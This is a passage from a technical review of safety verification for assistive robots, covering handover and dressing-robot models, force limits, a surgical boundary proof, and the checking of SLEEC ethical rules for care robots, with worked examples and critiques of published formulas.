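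Only the agents' tests found violations of the rule against releasing a leg when the sensors show that the person isn't ready. Araiza-Illan and colleagues attribute both violations to the robot failing to decide in time.

### Later comparisons

Some of the Bristol researchers later examined what corroboration should mean in a paper on automated vehicles, *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022). They note that the BERT 2 study used the word for results that are consistent with each other. The philosopher Karl Popper used it in a stronger sense, for a claim that has survived a serious attempt to prove it false. The paper suggests testing at the limits of a proof's assumptions and where requirements might conflict. For BERT 2, such tests could have a person touch the leg without gripping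 it, or let go just as the robot does.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, compared model checking, simulation and physical trials without tuning the simulator to the trials. Five robots moved carriers around a model cloakroom and had to stay out of a red zone in front of the fire exit. PRISM, two simulators and five physical trials all showed that the robots broke this rule. Robots were in the red zone for an average of 73 seconds per 200-second physical trial, but only 46 seconds in the more realistic simulator. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds in the trials and 11 in simulation. The PRISM models used data from the simulators, so their results were not independent evidence. A designer could still rely on the finding that the robots block the exit, but not on the simulated durations.

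*R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a simulator can predict the results of handovers to people. The study compared four methods for choosing how a robot should hold out an object, first in simulation, where the receiver was a hand that never moved, and then in 600 physical trials with 30 participants, with 150 trials for each method.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success with people |
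|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 73.3% |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 56.7% |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 63.3% |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 60.0% |

The method that did best in simulation also did best with people, but the one that came second in simulation came last with people. Zhang and colleagues attribute that drop to sensor noise and calibration errors, which were absent from the simulation. The other three did better with people than in simulation, perhaps because a real person moves their hand to meet the object. With 150 trials per method, chance could account for the smaller differences.

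*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI systems that write and test programs for physical machines, notes that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. In one case where they did, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones.

Instead of adjusting a simulator until it agrees with the trials, researchers can measure its error and correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run n situations both on the robot and in simulation, and N more in simulation only. If Yᵢ is the real score in situation i and fᵢ the simulated one, their estimate of the robot's average score is

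(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fⱼ

The first sum covers the n paired situations and the second covers all n + N. If the simulated average is 0.90 and the real robot scores 0.05 lower on average in the pairs, the corrected estimate is 0.85. The method also gives a valid confidence interval, but uncertainty about the correction limits how narrow it can get, however many simulations the researchers add.

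In tests with a robot arm that picked up and put down objects, pairing physical trials with simulated ones reduced the number of physical trials needed for the same precision by 20 to 25%. There was no reduction when the simulated and real scores were almost unrelated. Handovers would probably be harder to pair, because the simulator would have to reproduce what a particular volunteer did.

Building the formal model by hand can also introduce errors, as the repeated sensor readings showed. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reduces this work for robots that use ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. The designer describes the robot's components in an extended version of an existing modelling language, and the tool translates the whole system for statistical model checkers, although the designer still has to describe the person.

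Farrell and colleagues include the BERT 2 work among their case studies and say its main open problem is extending the approach beyond narrowly defined tasks. They also ask how to combine results from different methods into an overall level of confidence, and how to be sure that the methods are checking the same property. In the BERT 2 work, the methods sometimes checked different properties, since a person could be "ready" according to an observer, according to the sensors or by assumption.

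## Robots that touch the body

BERT 2 and the person it serves hold the same object for a moment, whereas a dressing robot is in contact with the person for most of the task, as it pulls a sleeve up their arm from the wrist to the shoulder. Because the robot cannot do this without contact, the requirements have to cover how hard it may pull, how quickly it must react and what it should do when the fabric catches.

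### From a list of hazards to ten states

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) examines what could go wrong when a two-armed robot helps somebody into a jacket. The researchers drew the robot's steps as a flowchart and applied five guide words to each step: omission, commission, early, late and value. For gripping the garment, an analyst using these words asks what happens if the robot fails to grip it, grips it when it shouldn't, grips too soon or too late, or grips with the wrong force. The researchers found 105 hazards from robot errors this way. In a separate analysis of the user's actions, they found another 41, including losing balance and getting tangled in the garment.

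They graded the harm on a scale from annoyance to serious injuries such as sprains, including annoyance because a robot that keeps interrupting or misjudging people may lose their trust. They also warned that an emergency stop, a common safety measure for industrial robots, can hurt someone who is halfway into a sleeve.

*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) models one of these hazards, the garment snag, as a parametric Markov chain with ten main states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next step depends only on the current state, and "parametric" means that letters stand for some of the probabilities. The table follows the code that the researchers published with the model.

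| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Dressing | Dressing (p₉), Potential snag (p₂), Undetected escalation (otherwise) |
| Potential snag | Potential snag (p₃), Choose a remedy (p₄), Undetected escalation (otherwise) |
| Undetected escalation | Abort |
| Choose a remedy | Ask the user (p₅), Robot frees the garment (p₆), Abort (otherwise) |
| Ask the user | Snag cleared (1 − p₈), Choose a remedy (p₈) |
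| Robot frees the garment | Snag cleared (p₇), another attempt (1 − p₇), Abort when time runs out |
| Snag cleared | Dressing, with the timer reset |
| Dressing complete | Home |
| Abort | Home |
| Home | Home (p₁₀), Dressing (1 − p₁₀) |

The Dressing and Potential snag states share a timer. When it runs out in either state, the next state is Dressing complete, so a sleeve still caught on the elbow at that moment counts as successfully put on.

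### Abort in at most 10% of runs

Rafiq and colleagues wrote the requirements in a temporal logic with probabilities. Two of them are

P≤0.1 [ ◇abort ]

P≥0.9 [ ◇complete ]

or in words, the robot aborts in at most 10% of runs and completes the dressing in at least 90%. The researchers give no reason for these percentages. They also don't report whether the model meets either bound. Their printed results concern two other events, undetected escalation and clearing a snag.

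The 90% bound is much weaker than it looks. After an abort the robot goes home, and if p₁₀ is below 1 it eventually starts dressing the person again. Every attempt has some chance of success, so the robot completes the dressing sooner or later with probability 1. A robot that aborted nine attempts and finished the tenth would satisfy the formula. The designer probably meant

P≥0.9 [ ¬abort U complete ]

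where U means "until", so that the robot must finish without aborting first. In this model, that is the same requirement as the 10% bound on aborts, since every run eventually leads to one outcome or the other.

### A formula in place of repeated checking

Running a model checker in the middle of dressing could take too long. Rafiq and colleagues instead used PRISM with an extension called PARAM, which treats chosen probabilities as letters and returns a formula for the result. The robot can then substitute its latest estimates into the formula, which takes only some arithmetic. For the probability that a snag ever escalates undetected, they print a formula equivalent to

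P = (99 − 98p₂ − 100p₂p₃) / (100 − 88p₂)

They describe p₃ as the probability that the robot keeps monitoring a potential snag without acting on it. The risk is supposed to rise with p₃, but in the formula it falls. At p₂ = 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 0.89 when p₃ = 0 and 0.45 when p₃ = 0.5.

The published code makes it possible to work out which is right. For a dressing task that lasts two time steps, the probability must satisfy

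P = (1 − p₂ − p₉)(1 + p₉) + p₂(1 − p₃ − p₄) + p₂p₄P

The first term covers escalations straight from Dressing, at the first step or after one uneventful step. The second covers escalations from Potential snag. The third covers cases where the robot notices the snag and responds. Whether it clears the snag or aborts, it later starts dressing again and faces the same risk. With p₄ = 0.88 and p₉ = 0.1, this equation gives exactly the printed formula. So the formula is correct for the model, but the text describes the effect of p₃ backwards. A higher p₃ lowers the computed risk because a robot that does nothing about a potential snag may reach the end of the timer, which the model counts as finishing.

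The formula is valid only for a small range of values. The probabilities of leaving a state cannot add up to more than 1, so p₂ can be at most 0.9 and p₃ at most 0.12, which rules out p₃ = 0.5. The researchers' chart of the risk runs from 0 to 1 for both probabilities, so only about a ninth of it covers possible values. In the published version, Rafiq and colleagues add that the formula is valid when 88p₂ − 100 is greater than 0, but this would require p₂ to be greater than 1.

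An undetected escalation always leads to an abort, so the robot aborts at least as often as snags escalate undetected. Within its valid range, the formula therefore gives a minimum abort rate. At p₂ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.1, that minimum is 0.43, which means the robot aborts in at least 43% of runs. This is still below 0.5, the level at which the researchers suggest the robot should react, so a robot that must meet the 10% limit needs a much lower trigger.

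The other printed formula gives the probability that the robot or the user ever clears a snag. Rafiq and colleagues conclude that strong performance by either can make up for weakness in the other. With the fixed values they chose, the formula supports this only when the user is strong and the robot is weak. The probability is 0.68 if the user always succeeds and the robot never does, but 0.32 if the reverse is true. When the modelled robot chooses a remedy, it tries to free the garment itself in only 5% of cases, so being good at it hardly helps.

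### One update with numbers

While it works, the robot replaces its starting estimates with what it observes. After k observations of what follows a state, the new estimate of a probability is

new estimate = c₀/(c₀ + k) × starting estimate + k/(c₀ + k) × observed frequency

This is a form of Bayesian updating, in which evidence gradually outweighs an initial belief. The number c₀ sets how many observations the initial belief is worth.

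Suppose the designer starts with p₂ = 0.8 and c₀ = 10, and p₃ is 0.1. The risk of an undetected escalation is then 0.43, as above. The robot goes through five steps in the Dressing state, and two of them lead to a potential snag. The new estimate is

p₂ = (10/15) × 0.8 + (5/15) × (2/5) = 0.67

and the formula now gives a risk of 0.65. This is above 0.5, so the robot would move more gently or abort.

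The method can also give older observations less weight, which helps if the user is getting tired or has changed position. If each observation counts half as much as the next one, and the two potential snags came first, the observed frequency drops from 0.4 to about 0.1. The estimate of p₂ becomes 0.57 and the risk becomes 0.75.

After these updates, the computed risk rose by half, even though the robot saw fewer potential snags than expected. That would be right if the robot had missed some, but perhaps the sleeve simply slid up the arm in the other three steps. The printed formula cannot represent this second possibility, because it fixes the probability of an uneventful step, p₉, at 0.1 and assigns everything else to undetected escalation. If the robot also updates p₉ using the three smooth steps, p₉ rises to 0.27. The equation from the code then gives a risk of 0.24, so the same five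 observations nearly halve the risk.

The robot may be unable to tell which calculation is right, because some escalations go undetected. To find out, somebody would have to watch dressing sessions and record the snags that the sensors missed. Rafiq and colleagues evaluated their formulas over ranges of assumed values and did not report a dressing session in which the robot used the formulas. They describe the analysis as a feasibility baseline and plan to validate it in simulators.

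### The force controller

The ten-state model does not include forces. A separate controller, below the decision layer, measures how hard the robot is pulling and can stop it. Rafiq and colleagues say they tested this controller but did not formally verify it.

A companion study, *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025), reports the tests. The controller treats a pull of more than 15 newtons as a potential snag and one of more than 35 newtons as hazardous. (Holding up a 3.5-kilogram weight takes about 35 newtons.) At the higher limit the robot pauses and goes slack enough for the user to move the garment. The user can then free the sleeve, or the robot can back off and try a slightly different path.

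The researchers based the limits on sessions in which an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve over the arms of seven healthy people, who imitated the stiff postures that can follow a stroke. They expect to adjust the limits for older people and stroke patients, whose joints may not tolerate 35 newtons.

Two healthy members of the research group then took part in the robot trials, with snags caused on purpose.

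| Response to a snag | Trials | Severe snags | Cleared | Trials ended early | Highest force reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User helps | 12 | 31 | 25 | 6 | 36.2 N |
| Robot tries alone | 9 | 23 | 20 | 3 | 35.9 N |
| No controller | 3 | 61 | none | 3 | 60.3 N |

The controller clearly limited the force. Without it, the user had to press the emergency stop in every trial. Users cleared 81% of severe snags, but half of their trials still ended in an abort because a typical trial had several snags and one failure ended it. These trials cannot show whether the robot would meet the 10% limit in ordinary use, where snags should be rarer.

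The robot also slows down when the user reports pain. In two of the three trials of this feature, the user asked for a speed below the robot's minimum and the robot aborted. It completed the task in the third. Users typed to a chatbot, which would be awkward for someone with one arm in a sleeve. The researchers plan to replace typing with speech.

### Avoid the person or touch them gently

A test on two people covers only the movements they made. To cover every movement a person might make, researchers have to reason about continuous motion, and for dressing they also have to define acceptable contact. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) did both in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*. They point out that if safety means never touching the person, a cautious robot may freeze beside the arm it is supposed to dress. They call the robot safe if at every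 moment it either avoids a collision or would cause only a harmless impact.

They measure the impact by

Ω = (1 + e) |v_R − v_H| / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

where v_R and v_H are the velocities of the robot and the human hand, m_R and m_H are their masses, and e describes how much they bounce. The robot must keep Ω below a chosen limit whenever contact is possible. Suppose the robot's moving mass is 4 kilograms, the person's is 2, nothing bounces and they meet at 0.3 metres a second. Then Ω is 0.4 kilogram-metres per second, the momentum that passes between them. If the contact lasts a fiftieth of a second, the average force is 20 newtons.

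The planner works as follows:

1. It learns from data how the person's hand moves in response to the robot, with a statistical method that also gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
2. It uses the predictions to draw a region around each place the hand could be over the next few steps, and does the same for the hand's velocity.
3. It looks for a path on which, for every position and velocity in those regions, the robot either misses the hand or meets it gently. Each path has to end with the robot standing still.
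4. If it finds no such path, the robot falls back on a safety stop.

Li and colleagues prove that a robot planning in this way stays safe for the whole session with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. This is much stronger than a guarantee for each moment, because a robot that is safe with probability 99.9% at each of 1,000 independent steps has only a 37% chance of staying safe through all of them. In experiments with a simulated task and a real dressing robot, allowing gentle contact also made the robot more efficient.

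The proof relies on strong assumptions. It requires the person's movement to be a fixed, smooth function of their position and the robot's, which excludes muscle spasms. It also requires stopping to be safe in every situation where the planner might stop. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues' warning about emergency stops gives reason to doubt that stopping is always safe during dressing, where a user who is off balance may need the robot to keep moving or let go.

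The definition of contact also omits snagged sleeves. The model treats the robot and the hand as two points, with no sleeve between them. If the sleeve catches and the gripper and arm both stop, their relative velocity and Ω are both zero, even if the fabric is pulling on the arm with 50 newtons. A dressing robot would need a limit on sustained force as well as on impact.

Other work relaxes assumptions about how people behave. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), the robot tracks how well its model predicts the person and becomes less certain when predictions are poor. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) plans around somebody who has not noticed the robot or will not help keep the interaction safe. The robot reasons about whether the person is aware of the danger.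 This could be useful around a patient with dementia, although the work is not specifically about care or contact.

### A boundary that a surgical tool cannot cross

*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) proves a result about a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool, and the robot senses the surgeon's push and turns it into movement. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a safe volume with flat boundaries. The robot slows the tool as it approaches a boundary and should never let it cross.

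The existing algorithm handled the boundaries one after another, removing some or all of the tool's velocity towards each. This can fail in a sharp corner. Suppose the tool is in a corner where two boundaries meet at 60 degrees. After the robot removes all movement towards the first boundary, the tool is heading towards the second at 8 millimetres a second. To cancel this, the robot adds 8 millimetres a second directly away from the second boundary. At this angle, half of that added velocity points through the first boundary, so the tool crosses it at 4 millimetres a second. The researchers found the general form of this failure when they tried and failed to prove the algorithm safe.

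Their new algorithm scales down the tool's whole velocity instead, which never turns the tool towards another boundary. Because the robot takes up to 18.2 milliseconds to react, it predicts how far the tool would travel towards each boundary in that time and scales the velocity so that the tool may reach the boundary but not cross it. If the tool is half a millimetre from a boundary and would travel 2 millimetres straight towards it, the robot allows a quarter of the speed. With several boundaries, it uses the lowest speed that any of them requires.

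A model checker would have had to check three boundaries, then four, and so on. Kouskoulas and colleagues used theorem proving, in which a person guides a program through a proof that the program checks step by step. They proved a statement of the form

safe → [control] safe

which means that if the tool starts on the safe side of every boundary, it is still there after any run of the control algorithm. The proof covers any number of flat boundaries at any angles. It has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

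The theorem is about an idealised robot. Kouskoulas and colleagues replaced a variable factor in the control equation with a constant, and they assumed that the surgeon's push changes at a steady rate between one reaction and the next. The theorem also covers only the tool's position, so it sets no limit on how hard the tool presses on tissue inside the safe volume. Ayub and Hasan later applied probabilistic methods to an algorithm of this type in *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2017).

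A force limit for dressing could take a similar form, for example

(force ≤ 35 N) → [control] (force ≤ 40 N)

The 5-newton margin allows for the force that builds up before the robot reacts. In the companion study's logs, the robot stopped 4 to 141 milliseconds after the force passed 35 newtons. If a caught sleeve behaves like a spring, the extra force is roughly its stiffness times the speed at which the arm and gripper move apart times the delay. In one logged snag, the force rose by about 2.6 newtons a second, so even the longest delay would have added less than half a newton.

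That was a slow pull by the robot on a healthy volunteer. If somebody jerks their arm back at a metre a second and the fabric has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the force rises by 70 newtons in 141 milliseconds. The proof would therefore need to assume a limit on how fast the user can pull away, which the robot cannot control.

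## Checking what users expect

Users expect a care robot to avoid injuring them, but also to protect their privacy, ask before acting on their behalf and accept a refusal. A dressing robot could stay within every force limit and still violate a user's privacy by undressing them in front of an open window. Researchers have found ways to write such expectations as precise rules and check them with tools like those used for safety properties.

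### Safe and trusted

Trust is a user's attitude towards a robot, and it may not match how safely the robot behaves. A user may trust an unsafe robot because it is polite, or distrust a safe one because it is rude.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues tested how a robot's errors affect people's trust in it. Participants met a home companion robot that either worked correctly or made mistakes. Those who saw the mistakes rated the robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but were not much less willing to follow its unusual requests. Their willingness depended more on the type of request, such as whether its effects could be undone. Distrust may therefore give people little protection against a faulty robot, which is a reason to restrict what the robot may ask them to do.

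People's expectations also depend on who they are. For *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) observed and interviewed seven caregivers at a home for older people in the United States. They recommend that robots fit into caregivers' routines, adapt to each resident's abilities and give feedback to everyone involved. Earlier studies they review found that professional caregivers worried about cameras and microphones violating residents' privacy and dignity. In one trial, older people with cognitive impairments enjoyed using a home robot, but their relatives wanted to set it up and control it. A requirement that the robot "respects the user's choices" must therefore specify who counts as the user.

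Rules for robots can take the same form as the consent rule that Stegner and Mutlu followed themselves. The researcher went into a resident's room with the caregiver unless the resident objected, in which case the researcher waited outside.

### From principles to rules

A rule such as "ask before calling for help" is much easier to check than a principle such as "respect autonomy". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process for turning principles into checkable requirements, called SLEEC rules after the initials of the five kinds of norm. Designers list the robot's capabilities, work out rules with people from several professions, check the rules for faults, build the robot to follow them and verify that it does. If they cannot complete a stage, they cancel the robot,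 which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome.

Their example is ALMI, a project that used a TIAGo robot to help a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The project team worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two jobs for the robot: helping to cook pasta, and calling for help after a fall or a fire.

The designers describe the robot's capabilities as events and measures. An event happens at a particular moment, such as the smoke alarm sounding or the robot making a call. A measure is a value that the robot can read when it needs to, such as whether the user is busy. Some capabilities create new concerns, since a camera that can detect a fall can also film a visitor. Other capabilities become necessary because of a principle. If the robot can tell that somebody is unwell, a duty of care means it should also be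 able to get help.

Next, the designers choose a proxy for each principle, meaning something concrete that can stand for it. Assent is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can use voice recognition to check whether the user assents. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users then discuss when the robot should and should not use each capability. Three of the resulting rules are:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
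|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | it is mealtime | tell the user within 10 minutes | the user is busy; then remind them later |
| R2 | the smoke alarm sounds | call emergency support within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | somebody is on the floor | call emergency support within 4 minutes | the person does not assent; then do not call for 4 minutes |

A rule can have several exceptions. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate a rule about a nursing-home robot that opens the curtains on request into ordinary logic. With slightly longer names than theirs, it reads

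(asked ∧ dressed) → open

(asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed) → (keep closed ∧ explain)

(asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed) → open

These formulas represent privacy with the condition "dressed" and empathy with "distressed". The robot protects an undressed person's privacy, but complies with a request if refusing would leave them highly distressed. A tool can check the formulas regardless of what these conditions mean, so somebody still has to decide whether they are good proxies for privacy and empathy, and how the robot will detect them.

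### A fall and a fire

R2 and R3 both seem reasonable, but the robot cannot always obey both. If somebody falls and does not agree to a call, and the smoke alarm then goes off, R2 requires a call that R3 forbids.

Calinescu and colleagues are inconsistent about how long R3 forbids calls. Their list of rules gives four minutes, as in the table above, but their explanation of the conflict uses three. It is easiest to work out the general case first. Let the fall happen at time 0, the ban last b minutes and the alarm sound at time a, after the fall or at the same moment. R2 needs a call at some time in [a, a + 2], and R3 forbids calls throughout [0, b]. The robot cannot obey both if the ban covers the whole of the first interval, which happens when

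0 ≤ a ≤ b − 2

With the four-minute ban, it is impossible to obey both rules if the alarm sounds within two minutes after the fall. With a three-minute ban, that period is one minute. Both periods include their last moment, as time limits do in the published definition of the rules.

| Alarm after the fall | R2 requires a call between | Times left with a four-minute ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 0 and 2 min | none |
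| 2 min | 2 and 4 min | none |
| 3 min | 3 and 5 min | after 4 min, up to 5 min |
| 5 min | 5 and 7 min | all |

In the third row, the robot can wait a little over a minute and then call, so there is no conflict. The behaviour is still poor, since the robot delays reporting a fire because of what somebody said about a fall.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. Then b − 2 is negative, so no alarm after the fall can make the rules impossible to obey. The rules can still conflict if an alarm sounds before the fall and the robot has not called by the time the person falls. For example, if the alarm sounded 90 seconds before the fall, the robot has 30 seconds left to obey R2, but R3 forbids calls for the next minute. A robot that calls as soon as an alarm sounds would avoid this conflict, but the rules do not require it to call immediately.

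One way to close this gap is to add an exception to R3 for a smoke alarm that is already sounding when the person falls. Calinescu and colleagues say that the working robot should give the smoke alarm priority, but the written rules do not include that priority, so a tool that checks the rules cannot take it into account. The conflict arises partly because both rules use the same event, "call emergency support". If the robot could call the fire service and an ambulance separately, a person could refuse the ambulance without stopping the robot from reporting the fire.

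R3 also has a problem with consent. In the published definition, the robot reads its measures when the rule is triggered. If the person does not assent at first but asks for help a minute later, the original R3 still forbids the call for another three minutes. When the ban ends, the rule allows a call but does not require one.

### Four faults in a set of rules

The definition comes from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), which also defines the faults that a set of rules can have. L(R) is the set of all runs that obey every rule in R.

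| Fault | Meaning | Formal condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | in some situation, the robot must break a rule whatever it does next | no continuation of that situation is in L(R) | R2 and R3 |
| Redundancy | removing rule r would allow nothing new | L(R without r) ⊆ L(R) | "open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request", if other rules require a signal at once and open curtains within 20 minutes of the signal |
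| Insufficiency | the robot can obey every rule and still do something unacceptable, c | L(R) ∩ L(c) ≠ ∅ | under R1, a user who is busy at mealtime may never hear about the meal |
| Over-restrictiveness | the rules exclude something the robot is meant to do, p | L(R) ∩ L(p) = ∅ | the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it cannot stay for 30 |

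The three ALMI rules in the earlier table illustrate insufficiency. "Remind them later" has no deadline, and no rule covers what happens afterwards. This gap is serious for a user who forgets to eat.

ALMI's original R3 is also too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 forbids the robot to call for help during the first four minutes, when the person may need it most. Calinescu and colleagues revised the rule so that the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person reacts. A confused person who answers without agreeing or refusing still counts as not assenting.

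Two tools can find these faults. SLEEC-TK translates rules into a notation for timed processes and uses a model checker to look for conflicts and redundancies between pairs of rules. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set of rules into logic and can find all four faults. A tool that compares rules in pairs would miss the redundant curtains rule, because neither of the other two curtains rules makes it redundant alone. Feng and colleagues explain that LEGOS-SLEEC detects conflicts in which one rule directly blocks the response to another, but misses some less direct ones.

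LEGOS-SLEEC checked a fuller set of 39 rules for ALMI in about 30 seconds and found three conflicts and two possible insufficiencies. The rule writers accepted one of the insufficiencies as a real problem and dismissed the other. Across nine systems with 233 rules in all, they accepted 20 conflicts, eight redundancies, two cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 insufficiencies. The most common repair was to add a rule. The rule writers included a lawyer, an ethicist and a psychologist, but they also co-wrote the paper, so the study provides little evidence of how well outsiders could use the tool.

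The tool can find an insufficiency only if somebody has first described the unacceptable behaviour, and people may disagree about what is unacceptable. One discussion was about whether it was bad behaviour to let patients disconnect their own health sensors.

The reports also have to make sense to non-programmers. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reduced the report on an ALMI conflict from 15 measures to the three that mattered. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all solved problems faster with the new reports. But they used the old and new versions on different systems, and the new version also had auto-completion, so it is hard to tell how much the reports helped.

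### Does the robot follow the rules?

A robot can still break rules that are consistent with each other, so SLEEC-TK can also compare the rules with a model of the robot, which engineers draw in a diagram language called RoboChart.

Calinescu and colleagues give an example in which the engineers have accidentally told ALMI to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The tool returns a counterexample in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. The robot abandons the ingredients three minutes later. After two more minutes, it checks that the user assents and then calls for help. The call comes five minutes after the fall, but R3 allows only four.

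One task delays another, as with the Care-O-bot's fridge warning, but R3 has a deadline, so the tool can report a one-minute delay as a violation.

### When a patient withdraws consent

People can change their minds about consent after the robot has started a task. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, studied this with a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. They write values such as autonomy as goals alongside the system's ordinary goals, then automatically translate all the goals into SLEEC rules. This makes it possible to trace a conflict between rules to the values behind them.

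In one example, a patient switches from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors. One rule forbids the system from continuing outdoor tracking after the switch. Another requires it to carry on with the task once it has started tracking. LEGOS-SLEEC reported the conflict.

Two requirements experts and the engineer responsible for the system then discussed what to do. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and removed the rule against outdoor tracking.

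Resolving the conflict this way also removed the rule that enforced the patient's decision. Someone who withdrew consent because they did not want to be tracked might not accept anonymous tracking either. No patient took part in the discussion. A tool can show that two requirements are incompatible, but it cannot determine whether the people who resolved the conflict had the right to give up either one.

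Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish hard constraints such as safety, which are not negotiable, from values such as autonomy and privacy, which allow some compromise. Consent does not clearly belong to either group, and experts in another study of care robots also disagreed about it.

### Enforcing rules while the robot works

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, put SLEEC rules into a separate program that runs alongside the robot. Unlike runtime verification, which only monitors, runtime enforcement also intervenes. When a rule applies, the program replaces the robot's planned action with the one the rule requires. Designers can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software.

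The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. Several are about courtesy. The robot greets patients in their own language and closes the door for those who care about privacy. If the room is too warm (26 °C or more), the robot asks permission to leave the door open. It encourages patients who complain of being tired, unless they prefer to exercise in silence.

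De Sanctis and colleagues also record which principles each part of a rule supports and which it overrides. For example, when a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they cannot eat yet. They note that this protects the patient's health but overrides their dignity and autonomy. A carer who disagrees with that choice can then see that it was deliberate.

Four academic experts reviewed the rules in separate interviews, and the researchers revised the rules as they went along. The experts generally found the rules correct and suggested clarifications and additions. They disagreed about the rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent, which the researchers had listed under autonomy. One expert argued that it reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, while two others thought it protects autonomy. The researchers sided with the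 first expert. The robot behaves the same way under either label, but the label could affect who may change the rule later, because a patient can decide to give up some autonomy but usually cannot cancel a legal duty. All four experts had published work on SLEEC rules, and the researchers interviewed no patients or nurses.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the program on 750 random combinations of conditions, and it chose the expected action every time. The action arrived an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a conversation. The time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but this matters only for rule sets much larger than the nine rules here.

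The tests supplied the conditions directly, so they did not include misheard answers or other sensing errors. In a separate demonstration, a real humanoid robot called ARI followed one of the rules. It displayed an exercise and, in another situation, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. The prototype could not yet handle time limits, such as the one-minute rest that this rule requires between exercises.

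### What "unless" means

The 750 correct results also depend on how the program interprets "unless". The mealtime rule for a patient who is not ready to eat has three exceptions:

1. Remind the patient to eat.
2. Unless they are asleep: wake them gently, and alert a nurse if this takes more than five minutes.
3. Unless they are in REM sleep: let them sleep and inform a nurse.
4. Unless they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar): alert a nurse.

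The program goes through the exceptions in order and stops at the first one that is false. If the patient is awake, it stops immediately, without checking the risk of hypoglycaemia. The robot then reminds an awake patient with dangerously low blood sugar to eat, but this rule does not make it alert a nurse. Another rule deals with low glucose, but only when the patient asks for food. The alarm might still be raised by the robot's main program, where De Sanctis and colleagues say severe physical problems during exercise should be handled.

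In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the robot follows the last exception that is true, so it would alert the nurse. The curtains rule does not reveal the difference, because under both interpretations the robot opens the curtains for somebody who is dressed and distressed. The 750 tests could not reveal it either, since the researchers used the same interpretation to work out the expected answers.

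Other researchers have also questioned how to translate "unless". Troquard and colleagues start by reading "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which is logically the same as "A or B". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) argues that this reading creates inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions, and proposes a fixed "when, then, unless, in which case" structure. The practical lesson for a care team is to test each exception separately, including cases where a later exception is true and an earlier one is false.

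### Manners in conversation

Courtesy also depends on the order and timing of what a robot says. Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues applied model checking to this problem in *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions* (2018). In their tool, a designer assembles an interaction from small parts, such as greeting somebody, asking a question or handing over an object. The tool checks the design against social norms written as logical formulas and shows where the design breaks them. The designer can then fix these problems before anybody meets the robot, while the design is still easy to change.

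As a simple example, suppose that a robot should greet a patient before giving instructions. The obvious formula is

¬instruct U greet

where U again means "until". This formula also requires the greeting to happen eventually, so it fails on a day when no patient comes. The designer needs to allow for that case:

(¬instruct U greet) ∨ □¬instruct

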